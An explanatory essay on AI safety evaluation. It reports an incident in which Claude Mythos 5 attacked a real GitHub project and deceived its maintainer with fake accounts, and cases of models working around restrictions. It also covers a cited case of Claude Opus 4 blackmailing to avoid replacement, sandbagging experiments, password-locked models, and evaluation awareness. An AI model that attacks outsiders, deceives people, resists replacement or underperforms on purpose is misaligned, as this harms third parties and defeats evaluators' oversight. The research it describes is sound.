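The most informative recent case began as a test of skill. In a July 2026 security exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without Anthropic's cyber safeguards, as it usually did to see the full extent of a model's skill.

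AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, which left them without an apparent solution and, Cyber Daily reports, pushed the models towards more inventive and more transgressive approaches. AISI hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. Until then, it hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, needed such an instruction.

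Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) recounts the worst run. After the expected methods failed, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted the code-sharing site GitHub. It mistook a stranger's project there for part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. Mythos 5 then created accounts that posed as other people and used them to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out.

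UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. Anthropic described the deception of the maintainer as "a severe form of dishonesty" that it had not seen in any internal evaluation.

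Mythos 5 attempted the attack, and in the worst run the attempt failed because a person was careful twice. Earlier tests had given little warning. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

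### The replays

An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can process at once, so it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to find out what Mythos 5 had responded to. They edited the summary from just before the model submitted its code, correcting phrases that described real people as simulated and adding up to 16 clarifications. Each clarification suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then resumed from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated every reply the model received, so nothing reached the real internet.

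With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in all 25 replays. Applied in reverse, the rule of three puts the 95% lower limit on the attack rate near 88%. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A model might follow instructions about scope more strictly in ordinary use, because they would normally come from the developer or the user and not from the model's own notes.

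In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, warnings were much more effective before the attack began than after. When researchers edited Mythos 5's notes beforehand to say that its actions could hurt real people, it started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributed this to momentum, meaning that after several steps the model took its own progress notes as evidence that the approach was already sound.

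The two sets of results are consistent if timing matters. Järviniemi and colleagues intervened after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared its code, which may be why even 16 clarifications made no difference. Mythos 5's propensity to attack therefore can't be given as a single number. An evaluator would have measured 13% by always giving a warning at the start, but close to 100% by giving the same warning halfway through.

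### What the models said and what they did

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model directly at the same point in the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. With more clarifications, it gave this answer even more often, but its attack rate didn't fall.

Five other models also often attacked in replays where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8). Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, the results are strong evidence against assessing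 a model by asking it whether a harmful act would be wrong, because a correct answer did not predict what these models did.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion it needed to finish the task influenced how it read the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Every error favoured carrying on with the task, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain them.

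Those are good reasons to suspect motivated reasoning, but the evidence is indirect. It is mostly text the models produced about themselves, and AISI doesn't know how Anthropic trained them. The models also considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so many replays contained no reasoning about harm to explain.

### One behaviour in 100 scenarios

The AISI team built 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each, they told the model what it was allowed to target and gave it a record of failed attempts so far. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote when they did not try this.

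| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
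| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for GPT-5.5's rate and 1% for Opus 5.5's. These limits are too low because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. If the scenario mostly determines what a model does, each model had only about 100 independent trials, and the limit for both is closer to 3%.

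The zero for GPT-5.5 is the less reassuring of the two. The model mostly held back because of obstacles, such as the difficulty of opening an account, rather than because it judged the attack to be wrong. In the replays of the July incident, which began with the attack already prepared, it often went ahead, though the figures are somewhat higher because they count preparations as well as attempts. The 500 runs without an attack therefore show only that GPT-5.5 didn't attack an outsider when the route was hard, not that it couldn't or wouldn't, and a more capable successor might find the route easy.

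Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the model had used all its turns.

### Models that suspect a test

Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-5.5 in both experiments and gave better reasons for its choices. But the newer Anthropic models, which attacked little or not at all, also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. A model may have learned to leave strangers alone, or to do so only when it thinks someone is checking, and the test results would be the same in either case.

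Such evaluation awareness makes a result with no harmful acts weaker evidence, because it raises q, the chance that a capable and willing model would do no harm. It also shrinks the sample. If a model recognises the test in 90% of 300 runs and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 30 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If those 30 runs contain no harmful acts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the rate of harm when the model suspects nothing.

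Researchers have tried to measure whether models recognize tests separately from whether that recognition changes their behavior. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. This shows that a model can often spot a test when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

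In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 against covert rule-breaking, and the rate of this behavior fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often that it was in a test. They found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. They couldn't tell how much, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to subtract the effect from a published rate.

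Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the results of its commands were made up. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real outsider. AISI's researchers point out that the attacks were still outside the scope they had set. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 24%, and for each of the other models it was under 10%.

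Some critics in 2025 thought the main problem was overstatement. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI complained in a July 2025 report that many tests of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and invited exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known test of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he called off its replacement. The researchers had set out to get this result and had closed off the model's other options until it appeared. They argued that such a test shows what a model will do in particular circumstances, not how often it will do it in ordinary use.

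The defence is sound but limited, since one case is enough to prove only that a behaviour is possible. The July 2026 incident is harder to dismiss as staged, because AISI was testing skill and nobody was trying to provoke an attack on a stranger. The unsolvable task put unintended pressure on the model, but users also give agents tasks with no solution.

Mythos 5's mistake also shows that a model can take the real world for a test. Anthropic had investigated three earlier incidents in which its models reached real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In 0.76% of internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that its model thought it was in a simulation. At that rate, a million real sessions would include 7,600 such cases. If models behave worse when they think that nothing is real, evaluators can't discard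 bad behaviour in a test just because the model said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence.

### Evidence from real use

Observing a model in real use removes much of the doubt about staging and supplies more trials than any laboratory can. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, it set aside 24 hours for about a dozen parallel safety assessments. *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that these found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic discovered later while monitoring its staff's use of the model.

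Anthropic reported more such behaviour in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. These incidents show that the behaviour occurs outside designed tests of propensity. Calculating a rate would also require the number of sessions in which Claude met a restriction it could have got around.

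Companies could in principle apply the rule of three to their own records. If a monitor reads a million real sessions and finds no attack, the upper limit on the attack rate is three in a million for the mixture of requests that customers send. That mixture changes as people find new uses, and the limit holds only if the monitor detects attacks reliably. In one of the three earlier incidents, Mythos 5 in its reasoning presented its actions as justified, and Anthropic found that its own monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged them.

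## Wrong answers that reveal knowledge

Clinicians often have to decide whether a patient can't do something or won't. Someone seeking compensation for a head injury may fail a memory test because the injury damaged their memory, or they may fail it on purpose to get a larger payment. Faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain is called malingering. Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020), in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment*, cite estimates of how common it is, from under 10% among medical patients with nothing to gain to as many as 40% among people in injury and disability cases.

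The pattern of wrong answers can distinguish people faking an injury from people who have one, because someone who wants to be sure of getting a question wrong has to know which answer is right. Counting failures doesn't distinguish them, just as counting harmless runs doesn't distinguish an unwilling model from an incapable one.

### Fifteen right out of fifty

Suppose an examiner shows a patient 50 drawings, then 50 pairs of drawings, each with one drawing from the first set and one new one. The patient has to say which of the two they saw before, and must guess if they don't know. This is a forced-choice test, and clinicians who use such tests to check whether a complaint is genuine call the method symptom validity testing. A patient who remembers nothing will get about 25 right. This patient gets 15. With X as the number of right answers and C(50, k) as the number of ways to get exactly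 k right, the probability that a guesser scores this low is:

P(X ≤ 15) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

Only about three in a thousand people guessing on all 50 questions would score 15 or lower. More likely, the patient recognised many of the drawings and chose the wrong one on purpose. If they recognised 20, got all of those wrong and guessed the remaining 30, we would expect 15 right answers. Scoring 15 this way takes more knowledge than scoring 25, which is the average score from guessing alone.

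People can score below chance for reasons other than dishonesty, so the 0.003 is not the probability that the patient is honest. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, list misunderstood instructions and faulty equipment among these reasons. They also describe a child with cochlear implants who had to say which of three loudspeakers a sound came from. The child was extremely tired and scored well below the range they expected from guessing.

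Even a simple test can work if the examinee doesn't see its purpose. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row, which a guesser would do less than once in a thousand attempts.

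The examinee also has to believe the task is hard. In a case that Hiscock and Hiscock published in 1989, a patient had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds, then choose it from two numbers. A five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, apparently because he thought a genuine patient would do worse after a longer delay.

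### The standard tests and what they miss

Pankratz and Erickson called a below-chance score the "smoking gun of intent" in 1990. In 1999 Slick, Sherman and Iverson published criteria for malingered cognitive problems that became the most widely accepted. Under these criteria, a score significantly below chance was enough to make a case "definite" if the person had something to gain and no illness explained the result. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls such scores the best determinant of malingering.

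The best-known test is the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), which uses 50 drawings in much the way described above. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, examiners show the drawings twice, test recognition after each showing, and suspect malingering if the second score is about 45 or lower. The cutoff is far above the 25 expected from guessing because the test is so easy that even patients with dementia usually score above chance.

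Most malingerers who fail the TOMM score in this higher range. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, researchers told 20 people to fake a memory problem and compared them with 20 who answered honestly. On the second trial, the fakers averaged 33, with scores from 6 to 50, and the honest group averaged almost exactly 50. Among real insurance claimants, the 11 whom the researchers judged to be probable malingerers averaged about 35, and the lowest scored 16. The fakers and the probable malingerers both scored low for this test, but on average they did better than someone guessing.

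Sherman and colleagues had expected many malingerers to score below chance, but later research showed that many, if not most, do not. They dropped the "definite" category in 2020, partly for this reason. Under their new criteria, an examiner can rely on either a single below-chance score or at least two failed validity tests with a low rate of false alarms. The person must also have something to gain, their results must conflict with other evidence about them, and illness must not fully explain the behaviour.

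How often people score below chance depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people who reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. The Portland Digit Recognition Test and the Word Memory Test produced more below-chance scores than the Test of Memory Malingering, and sections that seemed harder produced more than those that seemed easier. Using several tests also identified more people with below-chance scores than using one.

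Another way to catch more people is to relax the threshold. On 50 two-choice items, a score of 18 or lower is significant at the usual 5% level. In *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, Binder and Chafetz (2017) argue for a 20% level, which would raise the cut-off to 21. That would accuse about one in six honest guessers, but genuine patients rarely have to guess on a test this easy, so few of them would be wrongly accused.

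Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, accepts that a score significantly below chance indicates malingering, but warns of substantial problems in interpreting scores that are below the usual cut-off and still far above chance.

### Why a pass proves little

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the below-chance criterion catches 40% to 60% of people told to malinger and clears about 95% of genuine cases. If it catches half, and 40% of examinees are malingering, Bayes' theorem gives an 87% probability of malingering for someone who scores below chance. For someone who doesn't, the probability falls only from 40% to 26%. If just 10% of examinees are malingering, the probability is 53% for someone who scores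 below chance and about 6% for someone who doesn't.

Orthey and colleagues attribute the misses to what examinees believe about the test. About 40% of people told to malinger simply choose wrong answers. Around 45% to 50% suspect that the examiner is looking for too many wrong answers, so they mix right and wrong ones and score near chance. Real claimants can also learn to do this. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* cites a survey in which 48% of US lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests.

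Orthey and colleagues asked students to pretend to be red-green colour-blind and to pick the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. They analysed the 73 who deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. The total score barely distinguished these students from simulated guessers, with an AUROC of 0.53. But people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Counting the switches raised the AUROC to 0.69.

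The researchers also made some squares fainter than others, which would make no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart. For 27.8% of the students, whether they chose the right or wrong answer depended on how faint the squares were. Only 5% of simulated guessers showed such a pattern.

Varying the difficulty of the questions can also expose simpler faking. Frederick and Foster gave people 100 puzzles that ranged from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest people score high on easy items and fall towards chance as the items get harder. The malingerers scored below chance on the easy items and rose towards chance on the hard ones, presumably because they could avoid the right answer only when they knew it.

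### Telling a model to underperform

Language models often take multiple-choice tests, so the clinical method looks easy to transfer to them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried it in April 2026 in a preregistered pilot, with the hypotheses and analysis on public record before the data came in. The pilot used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, each with at most about 8 billion weights.

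The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level benchmark with ten options per question, so random guessing gets 10% right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 trials. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. The first condition used a neutral prompt. The second told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model. The third warned only that examiners would scrutinise its errors. The fourth divided the questions among three prompts, which told the model to answer like a struggling undergraduate, to contradict the consensus, or to pick the option it thought least likely to be correct.

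Cacioli had decided that the method would deserve a larger study if at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance when the models were told to underperform. After correcting for twelve comparisons, this meant a score of roughly 6% or lower. None of the combinations scored that low, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

The results for economics show how differently the models responded to the two kinds of instruction:

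| Model | Neutral prompt | "Deliberately underperform" | "Pick the least likely answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Yet when the prompt asked for the least likely answer, Phi scored below chance in all four subjects and Qwen in all but law. Both could avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't make them do so.

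Cacioli's explanation is that "pick the least likely answer" defines an operation that a model can carry out on each question, while "underperform" sets only a vague overall goal. A model can meet that goal by answering more carelessly, which pushes its score towards chance but not below it. The wording of the prompt may matter even more. It told the models to perform like a much weaker model, which would score close to chance (10%), so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would not score below chance. Another sandbagging prompt, from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), tells the model both to perform like a less intelligent one and to get as many answers wrong as possible. A model that knows the subject cannot do both on questions with four or more options.

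The very low scores are also slightly weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. With ten options, a model can avoid the right answer almost every time by choosing an absurd one, without knowing which of the other nine is correct. Qwen's 2.4% therefore shows that it could recognise bad answers to economics questions, which takes some knowledge of economics but less than answering them. In a two-option test, ruling out one answer identifies the other, so avoiding the right answer takes as much knowledge as choosing it.

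### Llama's favourite letters

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, by favoring the letters E and F rather than by avoiding right answers. Under the neutral prompt, it had spread its choices fairly evenly over the ten letters. When told to underperform, it chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, whatever the question. Its physics score fell from 27.4% to 16.6% overall, but rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

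The options were in the same order in every condition, so those at E and F might simply have been the most tempting wrong ones. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), used the same three models and 2,000 questions but rotated each question's options by a random number of places, so that the text at C might move to G. Only Llama underperformed enough to be worth analysing.

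If Llama was choosing by letter, it should have kept the same letter after the rotation, and if it was choosing by content, its choice should have moved with the text. The preregistered test required the same letter on more than half of the questions. Llama kept the letter on 37.3%, followed the text on 19.7%, and did neither on the rest, so the result was ambiguous under the preregistered rules.

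The overall pattern of letters hardly changed, though. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the options rotated, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. When answering honestly in the original order, it got 38.0% right. Cacioli concludes that the instruction pulls Llama towards the middle letters but doesn't determine its choice on any particular question. These overall comparisons were also planned in advance, but only as supporting evidence, so the conclusion needs to be replicated. Rotation also keeps neighbouring options together, unlike a full shuffle, and it can't show whether Llama favours the letter E or the fifth place in the list.

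Cacioli suggests using this drift as a warning sign, measured by how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. On a scale where 1 means an even spread and 0 means the same letter every time, Llama's figure fell from 0.972 to 0.681. The check is easy to run and needs no access to the model's weights. But it has worked on one small model with one explicit prompt, and nobody knows how often an honest model under pressure would trigger it. A more capable model could avoid it by varying its letters.

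The letter habit can also lead testers to wrongly accuse a model of hiding what it knows. Llama scored 4.3% on questions with the answer at A, below the 10% expected from guessing. If every right answer had been at A, Llama would have seemed to know the answers and avoid them, when in fact it hardly ever chose A. Placing the right answer at random among the ten letters prevents this, because a model that ignores the content then scores 10% on average, however strong its habits are.

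### The best way to fail

A model that is deliberately underperforming to pass a safety test only has to score low enough, not as low as possible. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what a perfectly rational agent would do in that position. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random rewards.

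In their main example the agent takes 50 tests and has five possible actions on each. A test scores its response between 0 (totally safe) and 90 (extremely dangerous). The strongest action averages 78.4 points and the weakest 2.4. The agent wants points, but if its total reaches a limit, its developers shut it down or retrain it. If it stays under the limit, they release it, and it can use its strongest action for a further T′ rounds with nobody watching. During the tests, its expected future reward is:

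value = expected reward during the remaining tests + P(staying under the limit) × T′ × 78.4

With T′ = 100, freedom is worth 7,840 points. Each percentage point lost from the chance of release lowers the agent's expected score by 78.4 points, as much as its strongest action earns in a round. The agent therefore holds back, and it becomes more careful the longer it expects to be free.

Dyer and colleagues then asked whether an evaluator could tell this agent from an incapable one by the scores alone. They took an incapable agent to be one that always uses the weakest action. For any sequence of scores, the evaluator calculates how probable it would be from each agent and divides one probability by the other:

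likelihood ratio = P(scores | incapable) / P(scores | sandbagging)

The evaluator assumes the model is sandbagging unless the ratio is high enough. Clinicians do the opposite, assuming that a patient is guessing until the score makes this hard to believe. Reversing the burden of proof makes sense for a dangerous skill, because wrongly clearing a capable model is the worse error.

With a generous limit, the sandbagging agent can use its strongest action for the first few tests and behave well afterwards. A score of 90 on the first test has a 75% probability under the strongest action and 1% under the weakest, so a single early 90 favours sandbagging by 75 to 1. In simulations with a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly, however long the period of freedom.

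With a limit of 100 points, the test became almost useless when the agent expected as few as 100 rounds of freedom. Even the weakest action averages 120 points over 50 tests, so the agent has to use it nearly all the time, just as the incapable agent does. The scores then have almost the same probability under both explanations, and the ratio stays close to 1. Dyer and colleagues recommend keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom follows.

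This result comes from simulated agents, and the calculation needs information that nobody has about a language model, such as the exact odds of each score for each action and how much the model values being released. Dyer and colleagues also point out that an agent that knew about the test could sandbag in a way designed to beat it. The reason for the failure still applies to language models. A strict test gives a capable agent the strongest incentive to copy an incapable one exactly, and if the copy is perfect, the scores can't distinguish the two. Similarly, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), real models trained to imitate weaker ones escaped detection.

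### From patients to models

Clinical tests nearly always offer two options, while AI benchmarks usually offer four or more, which makes it harder to show that a score is below chance. Someone who gets every question wrong is significantly below chance at the 5% level after 5 questions with two options, 11 with four and 29 with ten. Steffens and colleagues found that with 20 questions and eight or more options, even a score of zero is compatible with guessing.

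Evaluators can make up for this by asking more questions, because a model doesn't get tired and a new run has no memory of the last one. On 50 two-option questions, only a score of 36% or lower is significantly below chance. On 500, the cutoff rises to about 46%, so the method would catch a model that avoided just a small share of the answers it knew. Clinicians can rarely ask a patient 500 questions. Their lenient 20% significance threshold would be a bad idea for models, which have to guess on hard questions.

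A model that answers honestly can also score below chance if the wrong options are attractive enough. On questions built around popular misconceptions, a model that shares them will do worse than random guessing. The drawings in a memory test don't have this problem, since nothing makes the new drawing look more familiar. To rule out this explanation for a low score, evaluators could check how weaker models do on the same questions.

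Motive is the largest difference. Sherman and colleagues require a clear external incentive before they diagnose malingering, because someone may also answer wrongly on purpose just to be treated as ill. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill doesn't need to establish a motive, since a score reliably below chance is enough to refute the claim of inability. But when the score is at or above chance, the examiner has to rely on how likely faking was to begin with. There are decades of estimates for patients, broken down by what they stand to gain, but no such base rate for models.

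In most experiments, the researchers give the model a motive to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical account of research on scheming, describes a study that gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Such a model has no reason to score below chance, because 49% also avoids the penalty and looks more natural than 5%. The same was true in *Propensities Please*, where the model learned that it could get 10 of 20 questions right without penalty and had already got 10 right. The researchers counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript, judged the error deliberate, which works as long as the model writes its intentions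 down. They didn't look for below-chance scores.

The break-in test can't show below-chance performance, because a model typing commands at random would almost never copy the customer records, so chance is already close to zero. Researchers could instead split the job into two-option questions, such as which of two commands would exploit a given flaw, with the order of the commands randomized. A model that chose the right command 15 times out of 50 would almost certainly know something about attacking servers, even if it had failed in all 300 runs of the break-in. It might still be unable to put the steps together.

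## Prompting and retraining a model to show what it can do

To find out whether a model can combine the steps of a break-in, researchers can try to remove whatever might be holding it back and run the full test again. They can change the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or they can retrain it. If the model then succeeds, it may have had the skill all along, or the researchers may have given it the skill in the process.

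### What a better prompt can prove

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger, et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

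On this definition, a model has a capability if one reasonable prompt brings it out, so a failed prompt does not show that the model lacks it. It is hard to guess which details of a prompt matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

For agents, information about their tools can matter more than the choice of model. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office tasks in simulated workspaces. Without instructions for using the tools, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. With full instructions, the best five models completed between 53% and 63% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% without the instructions in its developer's own agent program, which supplies some of the missing information, and 63% with them in another program. The low scores reflected how little the agents knew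 about their surroundings, so they don't show the limit of the agents' skill. Part of the instructions also made unsafe actions more common, so an evaluator who improves a prompt may change the model's inclinations as well as its success rate.

More attempts also help, up to a point. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. A well-funded attacker might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Taking the most common of many answers to biology questions didn't improve the score, because voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common one.

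How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on who might misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether their elicitation matches what likely attackers could do, and gives one developer 75%. That developer's methods included fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), teams of agents, optimised prompts and extra tools. It lost marks because it didn't explain what resources it expected attackers to have.

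Any of these methods can fail if the model refuses, so developers also train versions that comply with every request, often called helpful-only models. When OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero and the model kept its general capabilities. But this training targets only open refusal, so a model that pretends to try may go on underperforming afterward.

### Models told to do badly

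Early work on sandbagging used prompts to induce it. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under control instructions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites the same work as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble a less capable system. The experiment showed that a model can underperform selectively when told to, but it didn't test whether a model would do so on its own initiative.

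Later results are mixed. Two of the three small models tested by Cacioli (2026) mostly ignored a general instruction to underperform. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained a small model to underperform instead of instructing it, and the effect was much stronger. The model scored 85% on ordinary questions but 4%, far below chance, when the prompt suggested that it was being evaluated. The hint was worded differently from anything in the model's training, so the model was reacting to the idea of an evaluation, not to a particular phrase.

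An evaluator can undo a prompt's effect on a model by deleting the prompt. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) mentions a case in which removing a remark about monitoring returned a model to full performance. If the underperformance comes from training instead, evaluators may have to retrain the model to find out what it can do.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know when retraining brings out an ability that prompting has missed. They were concerned that a powerful model might deliberately behave harmlessly during evaluations, and that a developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Few natural examples are known, so the researchers made their own.

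A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a set phrase, the password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers can measure its true ability by using the password, then test how much of that ability they can recover without it. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion weights, and on most tasks they imitated a model with about 1 billion.

The main method was fine-tuning on correct answers, which came from GPT-4 for the code and mathematics problems and from reference solutions for the other tasks.

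| Task | Problems in the dataset | Correct examples needed to recover most of the ability | Best result, compared with using the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Close |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Few, but recovery was incomplete | Clearly lower |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

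On the tasks with long answers, 512 examples did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because the model learns less from a single letter than from a whole solution, and can memorise it more easily.

Retraining didn't always recover the full ability. On the task of explaining errors, the model never performed as well as it did with the password, however many examples it saw. The researchers had produced its best performance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and had worked better than training the model to imitate reference explanations. Retraining it to imitate those explanations could not fully restore that performance.

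Poor teachers caused a similar problem. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model became better than its teacher but often stayed well below its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had used examples from an earlier model to bring out Claude 3's skills in dangerous areas, so its results may have underestimated those skills. The problem gets worse as models improve, because an evaluator may have no teacher better than the model.

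Evaluators who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This recovered most of the ability on code and on explaining errors, provided the locked model was already getting a fair number of answers right. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-weight model that rarely answered correctly, which left few correct answers to reward.

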